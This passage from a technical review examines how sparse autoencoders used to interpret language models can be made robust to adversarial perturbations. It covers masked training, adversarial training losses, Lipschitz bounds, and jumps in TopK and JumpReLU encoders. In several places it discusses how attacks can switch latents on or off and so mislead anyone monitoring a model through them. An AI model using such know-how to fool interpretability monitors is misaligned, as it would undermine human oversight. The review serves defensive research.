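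Other work treats the balance as tunable. Sulam and colleagues, who also bound how far a Lasso code can move, observe that a larger sparsity penalty λ keeps inactive latents further from switching on but may increase errors on their task, image classification. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) compares robustness with reconstruction quality on handwritten digits and finds larger robustness margins at smaller Lipschitz constants. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) addresses the opposite problem by penalizing encoders that give distant inputs nearly the same code. None of the three studied SAEs on language models.

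### Unavoidable and removable changes

The code has to change only as much as is needed to keep the reconstruction accurate. In principle, a better encoder or dictionary could remove any change beyond that.

Harmless edits can change an autoencoder's latents by changing the model's own activations. Mei and Ma measured what share of the latents active before or after an edit were active both times. The share was 78% after a word substitution, but 36% to 39% after added context or formatting. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they then blocked attention to the added context so that information from it could not reach the token they measured. The recurring changes in the latents shrank to 5.5% of their original strength for irrelevant sentences and 9.6% for distracting tasks. Almost all of the change therefore originated in the model, although the encoder may have amplified it.

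If the model itself makes the codes unstable, the remedy is to make the model more stable, which may even improve reconstruction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trained SAEs on image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. At equal sparsity, the more robust the classifier, the better the SAE reconstructed its activations. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found the same at one layer of a transformer, where squared error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model, and 12% lower on normalized activations. These results measure reconstruction on ordinary inputs, not how the codes respond to an attack.

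There is more room to stabilize the support, the set of active latents, without losing much reconstruction. Suppose 29 of 64 active latents have a value of only 0.01, and a perturbation replaces them with 29 others of the same value. Only 38% of the latents involved are active both times, as in Mei and Ma's experiment with added context. But the code moves by only 0.08, and with a well-spread dictionary the reconstruction moves about as little. An SAE that left out such weak latents would lose only about 0.003 of explained variance. Leaving them out stabilizes the support only if few latents have values just above the new cutoff, because otherwise those will start switching on and off instead. A JumpReLU latent drops from its threshold straight to zero rather than fading out, so even a tiny movement of the activation can change the reconstruction noticeably.

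Strong latents can also change without improving reconstruction when near-duplicate columns replace one another. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which latents should be active, so training can be designed to favor the more stable choice. Chaudhry and colleagues do this by adding a penalty on the squared latents, which keeps the optimal code from changing abruptly when columns overlap. In a synthetic test with unrelated columns, the penalty slightly reduced explained variance. They note that it also tends to activate overlapping latents together, which can make them harder to interpret.

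Training for reconstruction does not always make an SAE lose latents, either. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 70 known features. When they combined two features, SAEs that were wide enough kept most of the latents that each feature activated alone. They did not test these SAEs against adversarial attacks, and real activations are less orderly than the artificial ones.

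Li and colleagues chose latents from among the strongest and switched off about 90% of them, so weak latents cannot explain this result. If a strong latent falls to zero, either the activation has changed, other latents have taken over its contribution, or the reconstruction has become worse. Measuring e, e′ and ‖x − x′‖ on the attacked texts would show how much of the change in the latents was unavoidable.

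### When to discard a perturbation

In the worked example, the loss of 0.04 matters only if the SAE should describe the perturbed activation. Measured against the original activation, the squared error is still 0.24. The theorem of Evangelista and colleagues likewise applies only when the perturbed signal is itself one that the network should reconstruct.

If an experimenter adds a vector directly to an activation, and no text could have produced the result, the vector is noise and the SAE should ignore it. But when an attacker changes the text, the model itself computes the new activation and uses it in later layers. Someone monitoring the model with the SAE needs a description of that activation, even if an attacker caused it.

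Discarding the attack is desirable when the SAE is used as a filter, meaning its reconstruction replaces the activation inside the model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on language models with adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt. Suffixes made for the unmodified model succeeded less often once an SAE was in place, and their success rate fell further as the SAE's L0 decreased. This fits the inequality, since a sparser code leaves out more of the activation and can leave out part of the attack. But the attackers had not adapted their suffixes to the SAE, and a sparser code also loses more of the ordinary content.

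Some reconstruction error is probably desirable. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) treats perfect reconstruction as a sign that an SAE is fitting noise, and Li and colleagues call for methods to denoise SAE codes. But noise is hard to recognize, and size is a poor guide to it. The tumour in the scanner experiment was small, but it was the one detail a doctor would have wanted to see. A better criterion is whether the discarded part affects what the model does next, which reconstruction error does not measure.

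## Training the encoder on perturbed inputs

An encoder can learn which input changes to ignore by training on examples of them. Random changes take the least compute to generate, and researchers have already trained SAEs on them. Adversarial training instead uses the most damaging changes an attack can find. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, but apparently nobody has yet used it to protect an SAE's latents. We can only infer how well it would work there from the mathematics of the training loss and from experiments on related networks.

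### Random masking

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace each token of the training text with the string "..." with 30% probability. They run the language model on the altered text and train the SAE to reconstruct the resulting activations. The training loss is otherwise standard.

Their first aim was to reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays off on some examples of that concept because a more specific latent already represents it there. Suppose one latent stands for "words starting with S" and another for "short words starting with S". Both should be active on the word "sun". But training favors using fewer latents, so it may add the general direction to the specific latent's column, allowing that latent to reconstruct the activation alone. The reconstruction is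 as good as before, but anyone who uses the general latent to find words starting with S will miss "sun".

Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that such shortcuts arise when tokens often occur together, and that masking breaks up these patterns. This can't fully explain the example above, because masking can't produce a short S-word that doesn't start with S. The explanation is more plausible for concepts that the model picks up from context.

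They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens, for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. All their experiments use one architecture, MatryoshkaBatchTopK, although their abstract reports improvements "across SAE architectures". MatryoshkaBatchTopK is a version of BatchTopK with nested groups of latents, designed partly to reduce absorption. The table gives their results without and with masking. A higher absorption score means less absorption, and sparse probing measures how well simple classifiers work when they can use only a few latents.

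| Measure | Model | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | Pythia | 86.1 → 88.5 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 97.4 → 98.0 |
| Absorption score | Gemma | 90.8 → 94.6 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Sparse probing | Pythia | 73.5 → 75.6 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| Sparse probing | Gemma | 74.5 → 74.2 | 73.3 → 77.3 | 74.7 → 74.2 | 75.7 → 75.4 |
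| Explained variance (%) | Pythia | 72.2 → 71.3 | 77.4 → 76.9 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 87.8 → 88.8 |
| Explained variance (%) | Gemma | 53.5 → 53.1 | 59.0 → 59.4 | 64.5 → 64.8 | 69.9 → 71.1 |

Absorption fell in six of the eight settings, most clearly in the sparsest SAEs. Probing results were weaker, with clear gains in three settings, small losses in four and a tie in one. Two tests that switched off chosen latents also gave mixed results. Reconstruction, measured by explained variance, improved in five settings and never worsened by as much as one percentage point. Heavier masking harmed reconstruction more. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, masking half of the tokens improved the absorption score to 89.6 but lowered explained variance to 69.5%. The tables give one number per setting and no error bars, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

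Classifiers that use SAE latents often do badly on data unlike their training data. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested such classifiers on eight datasets at an L0 of 20. Masking improved the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. This narrowed but did not close the gap with classifiers that use the raw activations.

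They ran no attack, and their training probably gives little protection against one. Masking always inserts the same neutral string, whereas an attacker can choose the most harmful token in the vocabulary. The loss also never compares the masked code with the unmasked one, so an SAE can reach a low loss and still give the two texts very different codes. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens, also gives little reason to expect protection against attacks. Its SAEs are trained on activations at all levels of masking, and their latents' activity varies by less than 15% between levels. This stability is useful, but changes in masking level are a normal part of how these models generate text and aren't chosen by an attacker.

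### From denoising autoencoders to worst-case noise

Training autoencoders on corrupted inputs is older than SAEs for language models. Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced the denoising autoencoder in 2008. They corrupted each input, for instance by setting randomly chosen pixels to zero, and trained the network to reconstruct the original. The network has to learn how pixels depend on one another to fill in the missing ones, since copying the input would reproduce the corruption.

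Masked regularization trains the SAE to reconstruct the language model's activations on corrupted text. A denoising version would instead encode the activation from the masked text and reconstruct the one from the unmasked text. The SAE would then have to infer context that the language model never received, which is an odd requirement for a tool meant to read the model's state.

Later researchers replaced random corruption with the worst corruption they could find. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes an earlier method of this type, the smooth encoder. For each training input, the method searches within a size limit for the change that moves the code furthest, then trains the encoder to give the original and changed inputs similar codes. These codes are not sparse, but the procedure has all the parts that an SAE would need.

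### The min-max problem

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

minimize over θ the average over x of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, δ) ]

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, x for an activation, δ for the perturbation, ε for the limit on its size and L for a loss that measures the damage δ does. The attacker chooses δ in the inner problem, and the trainer chooses θ in the outer one.

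Training starts with the choice of a budget, for example 10% of the activations' average length. For each batch of activations, the trainer then searches for harmful perturbations, usually by projected gradient steps. The search starts from a small random δ and repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + η g/‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and η is the step size. The function Π shortens δ to length ε if it has grown longer. After perhaps ten such steps, the trainer holds δ fixed and updates the encoder to lower its loss on x + δ. The next batch needs a new search, because the encoder has changed and old perturbations may no longer hurt it.

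SAEs complicate the search for a perturbation. If the loss is the distance between the clean and the perturbed code, its gradient is zero at δ = 0, where the two codes are equal, so the search needs a random start. A latent that is off also passes back no gradient, so gradients can't guide the search toward switching it on. An attacker can avoid this second problem by using the scores before the activation function. Otherwise, the encoder is trained against a weak attack, which may lead to gradient masking, where the encoder looks robust only because the attack's gradients are uninformative.

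If a perturbation δ leaves the set of active latents S unchanged, the code changes by E_S δ, where E_S contains the encoder rows of the active latents. The worst direction is then the one that E_S stretches most, which can be computed without a search. Penalties on the encoder's derivative use this shortcut. Searching for the worst perturbation is worth the extra compute when perturbations switch latents on or off.

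The trainer also has to decide whether to freeze the dictionary. Freezing it preserves the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, but a latent may still come to activate on different inputs, so anyone who has already labelled the latents would have to check the labels again.

### Three training targets

The loss L has to specify what the encoder should return for a perturbed activation. Here z(x) is the code of x and x̂(x) is its reconstruction. Three choices are common in work on other autoencoders and encoders.

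| Target | Loss | Main risk in an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The clean activation | ‖x − x̂(x + δ)‖² | Weak latents die |
| The perturbed activation | ‖x + δ − x̂(x + δ)‖² | The code can still change completely |
| The clean code | ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖² | The code shrinks towards zero |

**Rebuilding the clean activation** is denoising with adversarial noise. It has a hidden price for weak concepts. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length A to the activation and is present in 1% of inputs. If A is more than 2ε, no perturbation within the budget can make an input with the concept look like one without it, and a threshold halfway between the two works. If A is less than 2ε, the attacker can move both kinds of input to the same point. The encoder must return a single value v at that point, so its average loss is at least

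0.99v² + 0.01(A − v)²

which is smallest at v = 0.01A. An encoder that returns 0.01A for every input attains this minimum. The best robust encoder therefore ignores the concept altogether. The decoder's constant offset can supply the 0.01A, and the latent dies. Adversarial training here does not make the weak latent more reliable. It removes it.

The reconstruction-stability inequality also implies that if the language model actually computed x + δ, an SAE with a perfect score on this loss describes an activation the model no longer has.

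**Rebuilding the perturbed activation** avoids that difficulty. *CAT* (2025) applies this loss to the autoencoder of an image generator. It trains the autoencoder to properly reconstruct images that somebody has altered to stop such generators from learning from them, with the aim of restoring normal codes for these images. An SAE, however, can reconstruct an activation properly from the wrong code. For the earlier pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.14 is enough to move the activation from the first column to the second. If the encoder then switches the first latent off and the second on, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is zero, although the attacker has exchanged one concept for the other. The loss also rewards an SAE for using latents to represent the perturbation itself, which wastes them if no text could have produced that perturbation.

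**Keeping the clean code** addresses stability directly, and on its own it has a useless solution, a code of zero for every input. A reconstruction term rules that out but leaves a pull in the same direction. Consider a latent whose correct value is a, and an encoder that multiplies this value by s. If the attacker can shift the latent's score by ε and the stability term has weight β, the total loss is

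(1 − s)²a² + βs²ε²

and the best choice is s = a²/(a² + βε²). With ε = 0.2 and β = 10, a latent that should be 1 shrinks to 0.71, while a latent that should be 0.2 shrinks to 9% of its value. Once a latent has shrunk below its threshold, or out of the top K, it receives no gradient from the reconstruction and may never recover. The dictionary's columns must also stay at length one, as in ordinary training, or longer columns and smaller codes would lower the stability term for nothing.

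Training the encoder to match a fixed target removes the incentive to shrink its codes, because a zero code then scores badly. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) does this with a method named FARE, which protects the encoder of a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. FARE freezes a copy of the original encoder and trains a second copy to return, for attacked inputs, the code that the frozen one gives for the clean input. But the new encoder also learns to reproduce the old one's flaws, including absorbed features. The training can't always succeed, either. If two activations are less than 2ε apart and the frozen encoder activates different latents for them, some point lies within the attack budget ε of both, and the new encoder would have to return two different codes for that point. Such conflicts should be common in an SAE with thousands of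 latents, many of them near their thresholds.

A contrastive loss is another way to prevent collapse. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds one to SAE training. It rewards similar codes for activations from the same problem, across languages and token positions, and penalizes similar codes for different problems. Because the loss compares only the directions of codes, shrinking them does not lower it, and giving all problems the same code raises it. The paper pairs translations, but the same loss could pair each clean activation with its attacked version. The choice of pairs matters a lot, because the paper's version also rewards the SAE for discarding information about which language or token an activation comes from.

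The best-documented experiment combines two of these ideas. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose codes are dense rather than sparse. They retrained the encoder and left the decoder frozen. For each batch, they perturbed the images with a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. One loss term trained the encoder to turn perturbed images into codes from which the decoder could rebuild the clean images. A second term kept the encoder's codes for clean images close to those of the original encoder.

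Reconstruction of clean images improved on most measures. On the COCO image collection, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels, and FID, a measure of how unrealistic the reconstructions look, fell from 8.8 to 7.9. On images altered by PhotoGuard, a tool that disrupts image generators, the ratio rose from 19.7 to 27.2. When Lee and colleagues left out the second term, the ratio for clean images rose further, to 26.6, but FID almost doubled to 15.5. Judged by pixel error alone, the worse encoder would have looked better, and explained variance could be misleading in the same way for an SAE. Giving the second term ten times the weight instead reduced the ratio on PhotoGuard images to 21.8.

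So adversarial training need not damage an autoencoder. It is uncertain how far this applies to sparse autoencoders, because a perturbation can switch off latents in a sparse code, whereas a dense code can absorb it by shifting many values slightly. PhotoGuard was also designed with ordinary encoders in mind, and an attack optimized against the retrained encoder would be a harder test.

### The price of an attack step

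Researchers usually run the language model over the training text once, store the activations, and train the SAE on them. If the attacker perturbs these stored activations, each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the SAE. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes, so a ten-step attack raises the SAE's training compute to roughly eleven times the usual amount.

An attack on embeddings or tokens can't use stored activations, because each new perturbation produces a new activation. Each step therefore needs a forward pass through the language model up to the SAE's layer and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE with 4,096 latents has about 19 million weights, while the twelve layers before it have around 900 million. At this size, a step on embeddings takes about fifty times as much compute as a step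 on stored activations. An SAE with a million latents has nearly five billion weights, more than the language model itself, so the passes through the model become the smaller part of the compute.

Attacks on tokens take even more compute, because the search that Li and colleagues used needs a separate forward pass for every candidate token. A trainer could reduce the compute by starting from a finished SAE and training it only briefly against attacks. Lee and colleagues needed just 5,000 updates with 20 images each. A trainer could also collect attacked texts once and reuse them, but an encoder that has learned to resist a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

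### What attacks on activations leave out

Training on stored activations covers an edit to the text only if the edit moves the activation by less than the budget. If replacing a word moves it by 40% of its length, a budget of 10% is too small. Raising the budget to 40% would cover the edit, but the encoder would also have to resist changes of that size in every other direction, most of which correspond to no text. By the calculation above, every rare concept weaker than twice the new budget would also be at risk.

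The direction of a change in the activation matters as much as its size. When the input is edited, the language model's own layers turn the edit into a change in the activation, so the change tends to lie along directions that the model uses, and an SAE should respond to those directions. Attacking stored activations provides no way to distinguish a shift that means "this sentence is now negated" from a shift of equal length that means nothing.

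A single edit also changes the activations at many later tokens in related ways, but training on stored activations normally treats each token separately. An encoder trained this way could resist each small perturbation in isolation and still lose the same latent at all the tokens where a monitor might look for it.

A compromise would be to collect the changes that real edits cause, both harmless and harmful, and restrict the attack to combinations of the harmless ones. This would take some passes through the language model, but not ten per update. A person would again have to judge which edits are harmless.

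### Concept encoders that researchers have trained under attack

Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards, and of the web in general, found no SAE whose training included attacks on its own latents. They also found no transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input) trained this way. Discussion forums, where many SAE researchers post early results, may contain informal attempts. The published attacks on SAEs, including those of Li and colleagues and those in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, all target SAEs trained in the ordinary way.

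The closest match comes from image classification. A concept bottleneck model predicts human-defined concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) used attacks that erase a concept that is present or introduce one that is absent, while leaving the predicted class unchanged. Their defence perturbs each training image to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts.

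They tested the defence on 500 images each of handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays, leaving out images that the model had misjudged before the attack. With the training schedule they recommend, the success rate of the erasure attack fell from 51% to 18% for digits, from 59% to 23% for birds and from 54% to 1% for X-rays. Under introduction attacks, the number of false concepts fell from 102% to 13% of the original number of concepts for digits, but only from 31% to 23% for birds. In a third attack, which tries to disturb all concepts at once, the average change in a concept's value for X-rays fell from 0.7 to 0.0019. A fall this steep is a reason to suspect gradient masking and to try attacks that do not rely on gradients.

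These results show that adversarial training can protect a layer of concepts, but Sinha and colleagues had two advantages that an SAE trainer lacks. They could train on correct labels for every concept, whereas an SAE trainer has to use the clean code in their place. They also trained the entire image network, including the layers that turn pixels into activations, while an SAE receives activations that the perturbation has already changed.

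*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) also trains concept bottleneck models for robustness, but against an attacker who directly changes the concept values to change the predicted class. The training increases the size of the smallest change that succeeds. This protects the predicted class from wrong concept values but doesn't keep the values themselves correct.

### Features of adversarially trained models

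A developer can train the underlying model, instead of the SAE, to resist attacks. Several studies have examined how this affects the model's features, and most of them were testing whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. If it does, robust models should pack fewer features into each dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* found that, in very small networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity.

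Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features networks lose under adversarial training. The networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In the main experiment, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones, and the target was always the clean input. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. Networks trained without attacks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

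This result matches the calculation above, in which weak latents die, and the experiment's design made it almost inevitable. The budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1, so an attacker could create or erase any weak feature but no strong one. The experiment confirms that adversarial training removes features below the budget. It doesn't show how many features of a real model fall below a sensible budget, or whether losing them would matter.

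Larger networks do not always lose features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of several types and sizes on three datasets, with attack budgets from 0 to 0.3. They then trained SAEs on the classifiers and counted "effective features". The count is e^H, where H is the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity. Four equally active latents count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

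On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. On tasks with ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and prunes features from networks without it. They also report results that this doesn't explain, such as counts that rise under a mild attack and fall under a strong one. If the same is true of SAEs, a wide dictionary might reduce the loss of weak latents, but we can't tell from the count whether the features a network gains are the ones it would otherwise have lost.

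How the perturbation is limited affects whether adversarial training produces sparse weights. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied why a robust image classifier's output tends to depend on few pixels. They prove a result for two-layer networks, but a linear classifier with weights w illustrates the main idea. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the output can change by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this attack penalizes that sum, as the Lasso does, and so drives many weights to zero. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the output can change by up to ε‖w‖₂, and training no longer favors zero weights. The same algebra applies to each row of an SAE's encoder, where it concerns which inputs a latent depends on, not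 how many latents are active.

For language models, the main evidence is *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, also by Elimadi. Starting from GPT-2 Small, Elimadi trained one ordinary model and six adversarial ones on the same billion tokens. The attacks perturbed the embeddings in ten steps, with budgets of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The attack raised the prediction loss by 1.64 in the ordinary model and by 0.36 in the most robust one. In the most robust model, a one-step attack raised the loss nearly as much as the ten-step attack, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

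Elimadi then trained ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32 on both models. The comparison used sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which both models completed with the right name over 99% of the time. Across the test set, 1,612 different latents were active at the relevant tokens for the ordinary model and 1,196 for the robust one, 26% fewer. Since the SAEs had the same L0, this means that the robust model's latents recurred more often across prompts, not that each code was sparser. In the ordinary model, 343 latents accounted for 90% of the measured influence on the answer, compared with 276 in the robust model.

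The robust model was also easier to explain, but only when the explanation had to cover nearly all of its behaviour. Elimadi looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each model's behaviour on the task. To reproduce 95% of it, the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections and the robust model needed 2,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer than the robust one.

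The robust model did worse on a second task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, and the drop was larger for more robust models. Some of the missing latents may therefore have been useful. Elimadi also did not attack the SAEs' latents, so it is unknown whether the robust model's codes are any harder to manipulate. Even if they are, this remedy suits a developer who is still training a model. It doesn't help someone interpret a model already in use, because the robust version is a different model with different features.

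## Bounding how sharply the encoder can respond

If an encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε can move the code by at most Lε. Limiting L therefore protects against every perturbation, while adversarial training protects only against those its search finds. However, L is infinite for the most popular kinds of SAE, and it is difficult to make L small enough to be useful without ruining the latents.

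### The constant of a ReLU encoder

A ReLU encoder computes the scores Ex + b and sets the negative ones to zero. The scores of two activations x and x′ differ by E(x − x′), because the bias cancels. Setting negative numbers to zero can bring two scores closer together but can never move them further apart. Therefore

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖E(x − x′)‖ ≤ σ₁(E) ‖x − x′‖

where σ₁(E) is the largest singular value of E, also known as its spectral norm. It is the greatest factor by which E can stretch a vector. For a single latent, the same argument gives a constant equal to the length of its encoder row eᵢ, and the attacker's best direction is along that row.

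The bound for the whole code is usually pessimistic, because it allows for all latents being active at once. If only the latents in a set S are active, only their rows of E affect the code, and the local constant is σ₁(E_S). For 4,096 random rows of length one in 512 dimensions, σ₁(E) is about 3.8, but for a typical 64 of those rows it is about 1.4. An attacker will look for a set of 64 with a larger σ₁ than is typical, so a safe bound lies somewhere between these two values.

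Accurate reconstruction limits how low the constant can go. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) considers an SAE with one latent and no biases. It reconstructs x perfectly only if x = (e·x)d, where e is the encoder row and d is the dictionary column, and this forces e·d = 1. If the column has length one, the row must therefore have length at least one. With a shorter row, the latent's activation is lower than the true strength of its concept unless a positive bias makes up the difference, but that bias also makes the latent active when the concept is absent.

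A constant of 1 is too small for a wide SAE. The squared lengths of the encoder's rows add up to the sum of its squared singular values. In this example there are at most 512 singular values, so if none exceeds 1, the squared lengths of the 4,096 rows add up to at most 512. A typical row then has length 0.35 at most, and latents would activate at about a third of the strength of their concepts. The rows can all have length 1 only if σ₁(E) is at least √8, or about 2.8.

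Similar concepts need more than that. The earlier pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99 needed tenfold amplification, and each of the two latents needs a row of length about 7 to be 1 for one activation and 0 for the other. With rows no longer than 2, the encoder can fully separate two unit-length columns only if they are at least 0.5 apart, which means a cosine similarity of at most 0.875. A Lipschitz limit therefore also limits how finely the encoder can distinguish concepts.

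### Jumps in TopK and JumpReLU

If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.8 and its score rises from 0.799 to 0.801, the latent goes from 0 to 0.801, which is 400 times the change in the score. Between 0.7999 and 0.8001 the ratio is 4,000. The ratio grows without limit as the two scores approach the threshold from opposite sides, so no finite L exists.

TopK has the same defect when two latents have nearly equal scores and only one of them can be kept. With K = 2, if the scores change from (2.0, 1.101, 1.100) to (2.0, 1.100, 1.101), they move by 0.0014 but the code moves by 1.56, about 1,100 times as far. BatchTopK SAEs use a fixed threshold after training, so they jump as JumpReLU SAEs do.

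Something weaker still holds for JumpReLU. Its output equals ReLU applied to the score minus the threshold, plus the threshold itself whenever the latent is on. The first part has the constant σ₁(E), so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ σ₁(E) ‖x − x′‖ + √(Σ θᵢ²)

where θᵢ is the threshold of latent i and the sum runs over the latents that switch on or off. If ten latents with thresholds of 0.8 cross, the second term is 2.5 however small the perturbation was. Shrinking E does nothing about that term. It depends on how many latents lie close to their thresholds, which is a question of margins.

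Some published theory does not account for the jumps. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied how deleting some of a language model's weights to save compute affects an existing SAE. They prove that if this shifts an activation by δ, the reconstruction error grows by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole SAE, including the decoder. They assume that L is finite and note that ReLU satisfies this. However, their main experiments use the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which are JumpReLU SAEs, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) confirms.

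Even for ReLU, the bound gives little reason to prefer a small L. An SAE that reconstructs everything perfectly has L = 1 and no error after the shift, but the bound on its error is 2‖δ‖. The bound is lowest for an SAE with a constant output, which has L = 0. Gupte and colleagues kept each SAE fixed, so their experiments didn't test the effect of reducing L.

Their measurements are more useful than the bound. In the middle layers, deleting the smallest half of the weights by magnitude lowered explained variance from 0.876 to 0.778. The score on a test of whether switching off a concept's latents affects only that concept fell from 0.042 to 0.009. A shift can therefore leave reconstruction partly intact but make the latents useless in practice. Pruning caused this shift, and an attacker could choose a worse one.

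### Projections and sparsemax

Hindupur and colleagues describe several activation functions as projections, meaning that each function returns the permitted code nearest to the scores. For ReLU, the permitted codes have no negative entries. For TopK, they also have at most K non-zero entries.

The difference between the two is convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Non-negative codes form a convex set, but codes with at most one active latent do not, because the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which has two active latents. Scores of (1, 1) are equally far from (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the slightest change in the scores can make either code the closer one.

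Projection onto a convex set can't increase distances, and the proof is short. Let p and q be the projections of the scores u and v. Since p is the nearest permitted point to u, moving from p towards q cannot bring it closer to u, so (u − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. In the same way, (v − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

‖p − q‖² ≤ (u − v)·(p − q) ≤ ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖

and dividing by ‖p − q‖ leaves ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. Any encoder that follows a linear map E with such a projection therefore has a constant of at most σ₁(E).

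Sparsemax is a projection of this kind onto the non-negative codes whose entries add up to 1, and it also produces many exact zeros. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the resulting entries add up to 1. For the scores used earlier, (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5), τ is 1.05 and the code is (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0). If the third score rises to 1.15, the code moves by 0.08 to (0.92, 0.02, 0.07, 0, 0). The same change moves the TopK code with K = 2 by 1.59, because the third latent replaces the second.

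Bounding how sharply the encoder responds does not make the set of active latents more robust. All latents share the threshold τ, so an attacker can switch one off by strengthening another. For example, raising the first score from 2.0 to 2.1 lifts τ to 1.1, which switches off the second latent even though its own score is unchanged.

Two SAE designs use sparsemax. One is SpaDE, by Hindupur and colleagues, which gives each latent the score −α‖x − wᵢ‖², where wᵢ is a learned prototype and α controls the sparsity. This score gets steeper as x moves away from wᵢ, but the steepening comes from a term −α‖x‖² that is the same for all latents, and sparsemax's output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. The rest of the score is linear in x, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most 2ασ₁(W), where the rows of W are the prototypes. Sparser codes need a larger α, which weakens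 the guarantee. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to find concepts that no flat boundary can separate, not to be robust.

In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute the scores with attention, using the activation as the query and the same learned concept vectors for both the encoder and the decoder. These scores are also linear in x, so a finite constant exists. On GPT-2 Small with 3,072 latents, their SAE had a normalized squared error of 0.005, against 0.014 for TopK and 0.051 for JumpReLU. The comparison omits L0, so part of the advantage may come from activating more latents. Oddly, their SAE's error rose to 0.038 with 6,144 latents, then fell to 0.004 with 12,288.

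The evidence is clearer for the image model CLIP. Wang and colleagues kept only the ten latents most typical of each class and classified ImageNet pictures from the reconstructions. Accuracy was 42% with their SAE and 22% with a ReLU SAE. Replacing ReLU with sparsemax alone gave 40%, so most of the gain came from the activation function. They don't report testing the SAE against adversarial attacks.

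### Why the decoder needs a fixed scale

A sparsemax code sums to 1 however large the activation is, so the decoder's columns must be long enough to reproduce the activation's length. This makes the encoder's constant misleadingly small. Rescaling can have the same effect in any SAE. Dividing E, b and any thresholds by 100 and multiplying the dictionary by 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged and makes the encoder's constant 100 times smaller, but an attack still changes the same latents by the same proportion.

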